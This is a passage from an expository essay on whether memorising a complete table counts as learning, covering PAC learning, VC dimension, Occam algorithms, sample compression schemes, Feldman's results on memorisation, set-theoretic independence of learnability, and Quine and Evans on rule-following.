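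The choice of a class reflects what the learner assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David compare rats, which readily associate a new food with a later illness but not with an electric shock, with pigeons, which accept any explanation for the arrival of food. The rats learn from less experience because they consider fewer possibilities, while the table learner considers all of them.

But a small class need not consist of simple rules. Sutherland points out that the usual measures of a class's complexity do not change if we reverse the answers of all its concepts on some fixed set of instances. If we do this to the conjunctions on ten-bit strings, using a patternless set, most of the resulting concepts will look like random tables. The class still contains only 59,049 concepts, and the general bound still comes to about 140 examples. A learner that knew this class in advance could find a good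 approximation to a patternless concept without seeing most of its instances.

A learner can also combine a table of memorised examples with a restricted class of concepts. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that need not belong to the class, where the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best concept in it. Suppose that any two concepts in the class disagree on at most K instances. A learner can then memorise its m examples and use any one concept from the class to label the remaining instances. It can do worse than the best concept only on unseen instances where the two concepts disagree, so on average its error exceeds the best concept's by less than K/(e·m).

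The number of examples this learner needs grows in proportion to K. Ben-David and colleagues reduce this to the cube root of K by combining memorising with a search for the concept that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. For some classes this is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors, so memorising is part of a nearly optimal method even when the learner has a class to work with.

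### Repeated questions and new ones

The table learner PAC learns every concept even though, averaged over all concepts, it is right about new instances only half the time. This is possible because the definition of error covers every instance that D may produce, including those in the sample. After 2,360 examples drawn from 1,024 equally likely instances, about nine in ten test instances are repeats, and the table learner gets all of these right. It has learned nothing about the hundred or so instances that were not in the sample.

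Wolpert prefers to measure a learner's error only on instances outside the sample. By that measure, averaged over all concepts, the table learner never improves, and once it has seen every instance there is nothing left to measure. Whether memorising counts as learning therefore depends partly on whether the measure should include instances the learner has already seen. It should when estimating how often a spam filter will be right, if the same messages really do keep arriving. But repeats are no use as evidence that a pupil has grasped something beyond her exercises. Learning theorists mostly include repeats, which is why memorising can succeed as PAC learning when the instance set is small.

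### Receiving the whole table at once

A learner does not need 7,700 random examples if a teacher provides the complete table. But Valiant does not count explicit programming as learning, and a complete table is a program: for 000 answer "no", for 001 answer "yes", and so on. On that reading, someone has learned the concept if they filled in the table from experience, but not if they memorised a printed copy.

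The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because each entry in the table is also an ordinary labelled example. Valiant worried that a teacher could use chosen examples as a code, but a teacher who lists every instance in a standard order has no choice of examples to use in this way. A learner could also query Valiant's oracle on all 1,024 strings in order and record the answers, which would give her the same table with just as little thought.

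It would be odd to call this learning but deny that she learns anything from a printed copy. Valiant describes many familiar ways of learning as hybrids of being programmed and learning without any programming, and receiving a table seems to be such a hybrid.

In any case, Valiant's exclusion concerns how somebody got her answers, whereas error depends only on the answers themselves. On a finite instance set, the printed table, the table filled in from experience and the rule about odd numbers therefore all have zero error and count as fully competent. The mathematics doesn't determine whether the people with the tables lack anything that the person with the rule has.

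## Memorising when the instances are infinite in number

A complete table has a line for every instance, so nobody can write one out when there are infinitely many instances. A table of parity for strings of every length, for example, would never end. "Every instance memorised" can therefore only describe a limit that a growing table approaches, if it describes anything.

Whether infinitely many instances can be memorised depends partly on the kind of infinity. A set of instances is countable if its members fit into a numbered list that eventually reaches each of them. The bit strings of all finite lengths are countable, since we can list the strings of one bit, then those of two bits, and so on. Georg Cantor proved that the numbers from 0 to 1 are uncountable, meaning that any numbered list leaves some of them out.

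### A threshold between 0 and 1

Suppose X is the set of numbers from 0 to 1, and each concept contains all the numbers in X up to and including some threshold t. The numbers might be doses of a drug, and the members the safe doses. A simple learner uses the largest member it has seen as its own threshold, and answers "no" to everything if it has seen no members. It never accepts a non-member, so it can only be wrong about members larger than any it has seen.

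With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 29 examples are enough. If the members have total probability at most 0.1, the error cannot exceed 0.1. Otherwise, take the shortest stretch of numbers ending at t with probability at least 0.1. If an example falls in this stretch, so does the learner's threshold, and the numbers between that threshold and t have probability at most 0.1. Each example misses the stretch with probability at most 0.9, so all 29 miss it with probability at most 0.9^29, or about 0.047. This bound holds for every threshold and distribution.

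An argument by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* shows that 28 examples would be too few. Suppose D produces 0.2 just under 90% of the time and 0.8 the rest of the time. In about 5.2% of runs, all 28 examples are 0.2, so the learner has no evidence about 0.8. Unless it picks its answer for 0.8 at random, that answer is wrong for some thresholds, which puts its error above 10%.

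The table learner does far worse. If D is continuous, for example uniform, each number has probability zero, and so do the 29 stored numbers together. The next instance is therefore practically certain to be new. If t is 0.6, the table learner answers "no" to every new instance and is wrong 60% of the time, whether it has stored 29 examples or 29 million. The threshold learner has an average error of about 3.3% after 29 examples and only has to remember one number.

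A real computer rounds the numbers, which makes the instance set finite again. With nine decimal places there are about a billion instances, and the table learner could in principle fill its table. But after 29 million uniformly distributed examples, about 97% of the instances would still be missing. The infinite set is a good approximation to a finite one that is too large to memorise.

### Shattering and VC dimension

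The general bound for finite classes does not apply to thresholds, because there are infinitely many of them and ln |H| is infinite. A better measure of a class than its size is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who pioneered this approach around 1970. A class shatters a finite set of instances if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some concept in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every finite size.

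Thresholds have VC dimension 1. Some threshold concepts contain 0.5 and others do not, but none contains 0.7 without also containing 0.3, and the same problem arises for any other pair. Intervals, whose members are all the numbers between two end points, can label a pair in all four ways:

| 0.3 | 0.7 | An interval that gives these answers |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| yes | no | 0.2 to 0.4 |
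| no | yes | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| yes | yes | 0.2 to 0.8 |

No class of intervals shatters three numbers, because an interval that contains the smallest and largest also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2.

In 1989 Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, apart from a mild technical condition. It does not matter whether X is finite, countable or uncountable. For a class of dimension d, a learner can choose any concept in the class that fits its examples, provided that it has at least

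max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

of them. With our usual ε and δ, that is 1,124 examples for intervals. For thresholds it is 562, nearly twenty times as many as necessary, because the formula has to cover every class of dimension 1. A proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* that deals only with thresholds needs just 37 examples for any learner that picks a threshold consistent with what it has seen.

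A finite dimension is enough because it limits how many different ways the class can label a sample. There are 2^29, or about 537 million, ways to label 29 numbers, but intervals can produce only 436 of them. In general, a class of dimension d can label m instances in at most about (em/d)^d ways when m is larger than d. This bound grows much more slowly than 2^m, so an infinite class behaves on a sample like a fairly small finite one. A more careful version of the counting argument for finite classes then applies.

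If a class has infinite VC dimension, then for any m it shatters some set of 2m instances, and the no-free-lunch theorem for finite sets shows that m examples are not enough to learn it. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, although allowing at most s intervals reduces the dimension to 2s.

A class can have infinite VC dimension even if each of its concepts has a short description. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an example on the real line in which a single number θ determines each concept, which contains every x for which sin(θx) is positive. For every n, there are n points such that any labelling of them fits this formula for some θ. Knowing that the target has such a formula is therefore not enough to make it PAC learnable.

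The theorem also explains why fitting the data is not enough for the table learner. Its hypothesis fits every example, as the threshold learner's does, but it is a finite set of stored members rather than a threshold concept. The class of finite subsets of X has infinite VC dimension, because however a finite set of instances is labelled, those labelled as members form a finite subset. The guarantee covers only learners that choose their hypothesis from a class of finite VC dimension, so it does not cover the table learner.

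### A table that never ends

For the same reason, the class of all concepts on a countably infinite set has infinite dimension, so no learner PAC learns it. But here the table learner's error still goes to zero as the number of examples grows, for every distribution and whatever the concept. The probabilities of the instances add up to 1, so some finite set of instances accounts for 90% of the total, or 99%, or any other share below 100%. With enough examples, the table almost certainly contains all of these, and the learner can be wrong only on the instances that remain.

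Suppose X is the set of positive whole numbers and D produces 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. The numbers 1 to 4 account for 93.75% of the probability. After only 48 examples, there is less than a 5% chance that any of these four is missing from the table. The table learner therefore meets our usual standard, even though its table lacks infinitely many numbers.

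If D is uniform over the first million whole numbers, the table covers at most 0.0048% of the probability after 48 examples, and the learner needs about 2.3 million examples to cover 90% of it on average. No fixed number of examples m is enough for every distribution, because D may be uniform over 100 times m instances. The sample then covers at most 1% of the probability, and if all the instances are members, the table learner is wrong at least 99% of the time. This can happen even when the target is a threshold concept, "the whole numbers up to t", for which the threshold learner needs only 29 examples.

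In that argument, the distribution depends on the sample size. Berend and Kontorovich prove that a single distribution can also make the table learner's progress as slow as we like. For any sequence of numbers below 1 that decreases to zero, some distribution on the whole numbers keeps the average unseen probability above the sequence at every sample size. One such distribution leaves, on average, more than half the probability unseen after a thousand examples, more than 40% after a million and more than 30% after a billion. It spreads enough probability over instances that are each unlikely to appear in samples of those sizes.

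### Doubts about Memorize

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call their version of the table learner Memorize. If the stored copies of an instance have different labels, it predicts the most common one. Their book *Understanding Machine Learning* includes an exercise to prove that Memorize is consistent on every countable instance set, meaning that its error goes to zero for each concept and distribution.

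This seems to contradict the result that no learner can learn all concepts on an infinite set. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain that in the no-free-lunch theorem, as in the PAC definition, the number of examples is fixed before the concept and the distribution are chosen, whereas for consistency they are chosen first and the number of examples may depend on both.

Letting the number of examples depend on the target concept, but not on D, would not be enough for the table learner. Even if the target is the concept that contains every whole number, D can be uniform over far more instances than the sample contains. Such dependence does help with finite unions of intervals, where Blumer and colleagues describe a learner that needs more examples when the target has more intervals.

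Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that Memorize should count as a learner, since it does not use the examples it has seen to predict the labels of new ones. They conclude that consistency is a very weak requirement. Any PAC learner can become consistent for all concepts by switching to Memorize whenever it cannot show that its own hypothesis has a small error. Consistency also sets no limit in advance on how many examples a task will take. A learner can test its current hypothesis on fresh examples, but if the error is too large, how much longer it must continue may be unknown.

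Their doubt seems reasonable, but it applies equally to finite instance sets, where the table learner meets the PAC definition itself. Anyone who refuses to call Memorize a learner for that reason should also accept that a method can PAC learn a class without being a learner.

With a finite instance set, the table learner eventually has the whole concept, but with parity on strings of every length it never does, because at every stage its hypothesis is wrong on infinitely many strings. If D gives every string some probability, each string will almost certainly enter the table at some time, but there is no time at which they are all in it. Someone with the rule about odd numbers can answer for all of them now. A philosopher who imagines a completed infinite table has to imagine an infinite memory as well.

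### Three possible learning rates

Fixing the distribution first, as in the definition of consistency, leads to a different theory of which classes are easy to learn. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) argue that fixing it first is closer to practice, where the data source usually stays the same while the learner collects more data. They ask how fast the average error can fall as the number of examples n grows, when the constants in the rate may depend on the distribution.

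"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that, under mild technical conditions, every class with at least three concepts falls into one of three categories. The best possible rate is exponential, like e^(−n), or linear, like 1/n, or the class requires arbitrarily slow rates. In the last case, for any learner and any rate, however slow, some distribution keeps the error from falling faster than that rate.

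Thresholds on the whole numbers have an exponential rate. The largest member that D can produce has some probability p. The threshold learner's error is zero once it has seen that member, and the chance that it hasn't after n examples is (1 − p)^n. Thresholds on the numbers from 0 to 1 have only a linear rate, because under a continuous distribution a gap always remains below t, shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/n. Both classes have VC dimension 1, so PAC learning treats them alike.

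A class can also be learnable under one theory and not the other. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, X consists of separate blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more instances, one of each size, and each concept's members all lie in a single block. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. Yet even the table learner learns it at an exponential rate, because each target has finitely many members, the table learner can only be wrong about those it has not seen, and the chance of missing any particular one falls exponentially. Judged by its rate, memorising is therefore among the best methods for this class.

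The class of all concepts on the whole numbers requires arbitrarily slow rates. No learner has a guaranteed rate for this class, so the table learner's lack of one is not due to its crude method. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three rates to tasks with any fixed number of labels and treats arbitrarily slow rates as the counterpart of not being learnable.

On an uncountable set, some learners have an error that goes to zero for every distribution, but the table learner does not. A suitable nearest-neighbour method also stores every example, but it classifies a new number by a vote among the closest stored numbers, with more voters as the sample grows. Under a continuous distribution, its error goes to zero for any measurable concept, while the table learner makes no progress. The table learner fails because it does not use its stored examples to classify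 an instance outside its table, not because it stores them.

### Learnability that depends on the axioms

A list of stored instances could also answer a different problem, in which a learner sees a random, unlabelled sample of numbers from 0 to 1 and has to name a finite set that contains most of what the distribution D will produce. Reyzin, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, describes a similar problem for a website's owner, who has to choose an advertisement for the most frequent visitors before knowing who they will be. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) considers only distributions that produce countably many different numbers, so that a suitable finite set always exists.

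Naming only the numbers in the sample is not enough, because D may be uniform over 100 times as many numbers. The learner has to include numbers it has never seen. If X is the set of whole numbers, it can do this by naming every number up to the largest in its sample. By the same calculation as for thresholds, 29 examples are enough to cover 90% of the probability with 95% confidence. This works because each whole number has only finitely many others before it, a property that no ordering of the numbers from 0 to 1 has.

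The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If it is true, the numbers from 0 to 1 can be ordered so that each has only countably many before it. A post titled *Learnability*, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, uses this ordering to build a learner. The learner first finds the number in its sample that comes last in the ordering. That number and those before it are countable, so they can be put in a numbered list. The learner then finds the sample number that comes last in this list, and outputs every number up to and including that one. With enough examples, this finite set probably covers most of D.

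If there is one infinite size between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers, the learner needs three steps, and each further size adds another step. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the problem is solvable if and only if the number of sizes in between is finite. Work by Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen implies that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can neither prove nor refute that this number is finite, assuming the axioms are consistent. Reyzin gives the condition as the continuum hypothesis, which is stronger than necessary.

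This does not make ordinary PAC learning uncertain. A class can be shown to have VC dimension at least d by giving d instances and the finitely many concepts that shatter them, and this evidence does not depend on how many infinite sizes there are. Ben-David and colleagues do, however, rule out a similar measure that covers all learning problems, since no quantity that rests on such finite evidence can determine whether their problem is solvable.

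A later result comes closer to Valiant's original setting, in which all the random examples were members of the concept. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, study learners that see only members and must choose their hypothesis from the class. Some concepts in their class consist of a huge set A plus one extra instance, which they call a marker. The others have one member each. After seeing two different members of A, the learner can infer that the target contains all of A, but it has to guess the marker. If it guesses wrong, D may often produce the marker it wrongly included.

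The class has VC dimension 2, so it is easy to learn from positive and negative examples together. A learner that picks the marker at random from a long list is usually safe. A deterministic learner must make its guess depend on the sample, and for a certain very large cardinality of A, ZFC does not settle whether any such method works. This uncertainty does not arise when the instance set is countable.

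These results concern whether a learner exists as a mathematical function, even one that no computer could run. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, therefore calls the finite-set problem "independent" of the axioms and reserves "undecidable" for questions that no computer can answer in finite time. The two-step learner relies on an ordering that the axiom of choice guarantees exists but gives no way to construct.

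Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, shows that if learners must be Borel measurable, a broad category that excludes such arbitrary constructions, the problem on the numbers from 0 to 1 has no solution, whether or not the continuum hypothesis is true. This seems the more relevant answer for people and computers, which cannot use an ordering nobody can specify. They also have to write numbers in finite form, and there are only countably many ways to do that. Hart points out that the set-theoretic difficulty disappears if X contains only the rational numbers, which are countable. A learner can then put them in a numbered list and name every number up to the sampled one that comes last in the list, although the resulting set may be enormous.

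## Rules as compressed lists

On a finite instance set, a complete table and a rule for the same concept both have zero error, but they usually differ in length. The sentence that states the parity rule takes 408 bits at eight bits per character, while the table for ten-bit strings takes 1,024 bits.

Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a learner is a PAC learner if it can always fit its examples with a short enough hypothesis. The title refers to the principle of preferring simpler explanations, which is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham.

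### Occam algorithms

An Occam algorithm receives m examples of a concept and, in polynomial time, outputs a hypothesis that agrees with all of them. If the target's shortest description has s bits, the hypothesis may have at most s^c × m^α bits, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1 are constants fixed for each algorithm. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) give this definition in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of the 1994 textbook by Kearns and Vazirani, also lets the maximum length depend on the number of bits in an instance.

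Because α is less than 1, the hypothesis must grow more slowly than the data. If α is 1/2, for example, a hundred times as many examples allow a hypothesis only ten times as long.

The table learner does not meet this condition. It uses n bits to store each string and one more for the answer, so m different examples take m(n + 1) bits, and doubling the examples doubles the size of the table. The table stops growing once it contains every string, but the condition applies at every sample size, and for long strings the table violates it well before that point.

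### Why short hypotheses predict well

The proof relies on the bound for finite classes. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most L bits, so a learner that only considers hypotheses of that length chooses from fewer than 2^(L+1) of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, any such hypothesis that fits m random examples has error at most ε, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε)((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

An Occam algorithm may use longer hypotheses as m increases, so both sides of the inequality grow. But the right side grows only in proportion to m^α, so m eventually exceeds it. The number of examples required grows roughly as the square of s^c/ε if α is 1/2, and as the tenth power if α is 0.9. Kearns and Vazirani point out that the exponent goes to infinity as α approaches 1, which fits the intuition that a hypothesis that is as long as the data has little predictive power.

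For a large sample, the inequality requires the hypothesis to have fewer than about εm/ln 2 bits. With ε = 0.1, this allows one bit for every seven labels. A complete table for 1,024 instances can also meet this limit if the sample contains many repeats. The general bound required about 7,130 examples to learn an arbitrary concept on 1,024 instances, which is seven labels for each line of the table. By this argument, memorising works once the table is much shorter than the list of labels it accounts for. Blumer and colleagues later described their result as a relationship between data compression and learning.

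### Three conditions among a thousand variables

Suppose each instance has 1,000 bits and the target is a conjunction of three conditions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound for the elimination method is about 11,000 examples, because it depends on the total number of variables, even though 997 of them are irrelevant.

Kearns and Vazirani describe a learner that uses the non-members to find a shorter hypothesis. It first runs the elimination method, which may leave hundreds of conditions. It then builds a new conjunction from these, starting with the condition that rejects the most non-members in the sample. It adds the condition that rejects the most of those still left, and continues until the conjunction rejects them all. Leaving out conditions cannot make a conjunction reject a member, so the result still fits the whole sample.

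The three target conditions survive elimination, and together they reject every non-member. At each step, at least one of them therefore rejects a third or more of the non-members still left. With 1,410 examples, fewer than 1,410 × (2/3)^18 non-members remain after 18 steps, which is less than 1, so none remain. The hypothesis therefore has at most 18 conditions. Naming one of the 2,000 possible conditions takes 11 bits, so the whole hypothesis takes at most 198 bits. Putting L = 198 into the inequality gives 1,410 examples, about an eighth of the number for elimination. A table of those examples would take 1.4 million bits.

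The learner may use 18 conditions where three would do. Finding the smallest set of conditions that rejects all the non-members is another notoriously hard problem, as is finding the shortest hypothesis in several other classes. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, this difficulty was the main reason for inventing Occam algorithms, which only have to find a fairly short hypothesis.

### From learning back to short hypotheses

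In 1990 Board and Pitt proved a partial converse for the many classes that are closed under exception lists. If such a class has an efficient PAC learner, it also has an Occam algorithm. A class is closed under exception lists if an efficient procedure can take any concept in the class, reverse its answers for a given list of instances, and write the result as another concept in the class. Decision trees and circuits allow this, but conjunctions do not, because reversing a single answer usually produces something that is no longer a conjunction.

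To build the Occam algorithm, we treat the m examples as if they were the whole instance set and let the PAC learner draw its training data from them at random. It finds a hypothesis that is wrong about at most a fraction ε of the examples, and we correct those with an exception list. If the hypothesis grows in proportion to 1/ε, we can set ε to 1/√m, so that 10,000 examples leave at most 100 exceptions and a million leave at most 1,000. The hypothesis and the exception list then both grow more slowly than the data. If the hypothesis grows as a higher power of 1/ε, we can choose a larger ε, and their combined size still grows more slowly than m.

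In Board and Pitt's version, the permitted length also depended on δ. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, removed this dependence.

### Rebuilding a sample from a part of it

Bits are an awkward measure for concepts on the real numbers, because a threshold may have infinitely many digits. In 1986 Littlestone and Warmuth introduced sample compression schemes, which count examples instead. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026) describes such a scheme as two functions. The first takes any sample that fits a concept in the class and keeps at most k of the labelled examples, perhaps with a little side information. The second must use only what the first has kept to produce a hypothesis that correctly labels every example in the original sample. The same k must work for samples of every size.

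A threshold learner can rebuild its hypothesis from the largest member it has seen, and an interval learner can do so from the smallest and largest. In the earlier elimination example, the strings 1100 and 1001 were enough to rebuild "the first bit is 1 and the third bit is 0". But on an infinite set, the table learner needs every member it has stored to rebuild its hypothesis.

Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a class with a compression scheme is PAC learnable. *Labeled compression schemes for extremal classes* (2015) adds that the number of examples required grows in proportion to the size of the scheme. Take intervals, and fix two positions in the sample, such as the fifth and the ninth. The hypothesis built from those two examples does not depend on the other m − 2, which therefore test it just as fresh data would. If its error is above ε, it passes all these tests with probability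 less than (1 − ε)^(m−2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of positions, so the probability that any pair yields a bad hypothesis that fits the whole sample is less than

(m(m − 1)/2)(1 − ε)^(m−2).

With ε = 0.1 and m = 114, this is about 4.8%, and samples with fewer than two members add less than 0.1%. So 114 examples are enough for intervals, about a tenth of the 1,124 that the general formula requires.

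For almost thirty years, researchers did not know whether every PAC learnable class has a compression scheme. Earlier schemes kept a number of examples that grew with the logarithm of the sample size. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015) that every class of finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Their scheme keeps several small groups of examples, trains a hypothesis on each group, and predicts by majority vote. The side information records which examples belong to which group. Apart from technical conditions, this means a class is PAC learnable exactly when a bounded number of examples from any sample, plus a little side information, is enough to recover the sample's other labels.

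The size of Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme grows exponentially with d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues reduced this to roughly d², apart from logarithmic factors, in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026). The conjecture that a size proportional to d is always enough is still open. That rate would be the best possible, because *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) reports that some classes need at least d examples.

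In each of these schemes, the examples kept from the sample form a short table. The table determines the other answers only for someone who already knows the concept class. For example, a person who keeps 0.6 as the largest known safe dose can infer that 0.3 is safe only if they know that safety depends on a threshold.

### Concepts with no shorter rule

Parity on ten-bit strings has a description much shorter than its 1,024-bit table, but most concepts on those strings do not. There are 2^1024 concepts and fewer than 2^1014 descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits. In any given language, then, fewer than one concept in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. If someone creates a concept by tossing a coin for each string, it will almost certainly have no such description.

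No shorter rule exists for such a concept, so a person who memorises its table isn't missing one. If understanding is a kind of compression, there is nothing in the list to understand. She may not know that the answers came from coin tosses, but knowing this would not help her produce any of them. Someone who memorises the table for parity, however, lacks a description less than half as long that gives the same answers. Whether rote learning leaves anything out therefore depends on the concept as well as the learner.

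The choice of language has only a limited effect on how briefly concepts can be described. A language can have a one-letter name for any particular random concept, but it has too few short names to do this for more than a tiny fraction of them. Background knowledge can also shorten a description. Suppose someone already knows the earlier class of conjunctions with their answers reversed on a patternless set. She needs only 16 bits to pick out one member of the class, but she still has the patternless set in memory.

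### Rules with exceptions

Many things people learn lie somewhere between parity and coin tosses. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went" and "buy" becomes "bought". Suppose a speaker knows 10,000 verbs, of which 200 are irregular. A full table has 10,000 entries. The speaker could instead store the 200 irregular forms and a short rule that adds "-ed" to any verb not on the list. This gives the same answers with 2% of the entries, and it also gives an answer for verbs the speaker has never met.

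The rule "add -ed" is even shorter without a table of exceptions, but it produces "goed". Some irregular verbs resemble each other, such as "sing" and "ring", so a second rule could replace a few entries in the table, though "bring" would be an exception because its past tense is "brought". Nobody could predict "went" from "go", so a speaker has to memorise it. Knowing the past tenses of English therefore requires both a rule and a table, and someone who had only the rule would know less than someone who had memorised every past tense.

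### Rare examples worth memorising

A learner does not know in advance which examples are exceptions. An unusual form that turns up once may be too rare to be worth storing. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that a learner may still have to store such examples to achieve the best possible accuracy.

The theorem is about long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of instance are common and a great many rare kinds together make up a substantial share. In Feldman's basic model, the learner cannot reliably predict an instance's label from the labels of other instances. Its average error is then at least

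best possible error + τ × (expected number of mistakes on instances seen exactly once).

Here τ is the expected probability of an instance, given that it has appeared exactly once in the sample. Each mistake on such an instance adds τ to the error rate on average, because τ is the average probability that the instance comes up again.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 instances and 50,000 draws, where the i-th most common instance has probability proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples appear only once, and τ is at least 0.47/50,000. A learner that does not fit those examples has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common labels.

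The rarest instances have a probability of only about 0.09/50,000, so storing one brings very little benefit. But an instance that has appeared once may also have a probability near 1/50,000, and a single appearance does not show which kind it is. The learner must store every instance that has appeared once to be sure of having the useful ones.

Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner gets it right when the example is in the training data, but would probably get it wrong if that example were removed. By this definition, our table learner memorises only the members it has seen exactly once. If it has seen a member twice, it can still use the other copy, and for a non-member the default "no" is already right. The definition therefore measures how much an answer depends on one example, rather than whether the learner has stored that example.

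Feldman extends the theorem to data such as photographs, where the same picture rarely appears twice. Here the rare kinds are groups of similar pictures, such as one species of bird seen from one angle, and memorising one picture helps the model classify others in its group. This may explain why neural networks do well when they fit nearly all their training examples, including odd ones. Feldman cites an experiment on images of house numbers, in which a training method that protects privacy by limiting memorisation reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%.

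The theorem assumes that the label cannot be inferred from the other examples, so it does not favour tables over rules in general. When a rule does give the label, as with a rare but regular verb, there is no need to memorise it. But the theorem does limit how far a hypothesis can usefully be compressed, because one too short to include the exceptions will get them wrong.

### The dispute over Occam's razor

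Kearns and Vazirani present the theorem about Occam algorithms as a formal justification of Occam's razor in a restricted setting. Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues that the theorem does not justify the razor. The proof uses hypothesis length only to show that there are few hypotheses, and a set of very long hypotheses can also be small.

The conjunctions with reversed answers are an example. Most of them look like random tables, but there are only 59,049 of them. If a hypothesis from such a small set fits enough random examples, its length is no reason to trust it less. Shalizi makes the same point in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, and Judea Pearl made it in 1978, writing that the role of simplicity "was only incidental to the analysis".

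Herrmann proves a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses. Read the same way, that theorem would support preferring complexity. Herrmann also objects that a learner cannot know whether its limited set of hypotheses includes the target. On this view, Occam algorithms depend on the unstated assumption that the set contains something similar enough to the target to fit the data.

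Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the Anti-Occam algorithm is not well defined in general, because many languages can express the same concept at any length and so have no most complex hypotheses. They also reject the charge of a hidden assumption. The limit s^c × m^α is never less than s, so the permitted hypotheses always include the target. An arbitrary small set of long programs might not include it, and in practice probably none of those programs would fit the data.

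Herrmann had added that it would be more interesting if learnability implied the existence of an Occam algorithm. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that Board and Pitt proved this for many classes, but they do not think either theorem makes simple hypotheses more credible. They see length as a convenient way to organise a search when little is known about the target, since a learner can start with the shortest hypotheses and raise the limit until it reaches the target. They suspect the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor were "decorative prose".

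Their replies seem right but, as they largely acknowledge, do not answer Herrmann's main objection. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, accepts the objection and asks what the theory can justify instead. Whether a single hypothesis is simple depends on the language, but the VC dimension of a class does not depend on how we describe its members. To get a PAC guarantee, a learner must express its assumptions as a class of finite VC dimension. A smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee, which is a reason to prefer simple classes as far as the learner's knowledge allows. However, the simplest classes contain only one concept and leave nothing to learn. The guarantee is also only that the learner will probably do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class, which may still be bad.

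In a 2025 sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg considers learners that do not commit to one small class. Such a learner can rank a series of classes by VC dimension and choose the hypothesis that minimises its errors on the sample plus a penalty for the dimension of its class. In one example, there are 100 nested classes with dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best hypothesis is already in the 25th class, the guaranteed margin of error is little more than half of what it would be without the penalties. If the best hypothesis appears only in the last class, the margin is about 2% larger than without them. The possible gain is much greater than the possible loss, so preferring classes of low dimension makes sense even for someone who does not believe that the world is simple.

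This argument applies to learners that still have unseen instances to predict. Someone with a complete table has none, so preferring a simpler class cannot make her answers more accurate.

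## Having a list and having a rule: two speakers of one language

If someone with a complete table and someone with a rule always give the same answers, they can differ only in how they arrive at those answers. In debates about what speakers of a language know, philosophers of language have argued over whether such a difference is real and how anyone could detect it.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

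In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two systems of English grammar that accept exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by one system, and boys at another school learn it by the other, until nobody can hear a difference between them. A rule fits behaviour if it describes it truly. It guides behaviour only if it is among the causes, and Quine adds that the speaker must know the rule and be able to state it. Every boy's speech fits both systems, but only the one he learned guides him. Native speakers of English also fit both grammars, as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies, but neither guides them.

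Quine is criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular system of rules. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. We cannot use speakers' judgements about which sentences are grammatical to choose between the two. Asking speakers which division is the real one would not help, because nobody has yet explained what the question means. Quine is open to the idea of unconscious guidance, but wants evidence for it in what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances, such as accepting some transformations of a sentence and not others.

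Quine never doubts that English speakers have some rule. English has infinitely many sentences, so nobody can have learned them one by one. But in a finite language, a speaker could have memorised every sentence, and Quine's problem then applies to lists as well as rules.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans proposed a solution in a 1981 paper, "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge", using a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* applies to bald people, so *Fa* means that John is bald.

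One theory of this language is a lookup table with 100 entries, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another theory has 21 axioms, or basic statements. Ten specify what each name stands for, and ten specify the conditions under which each predicate applies. The last is that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for.

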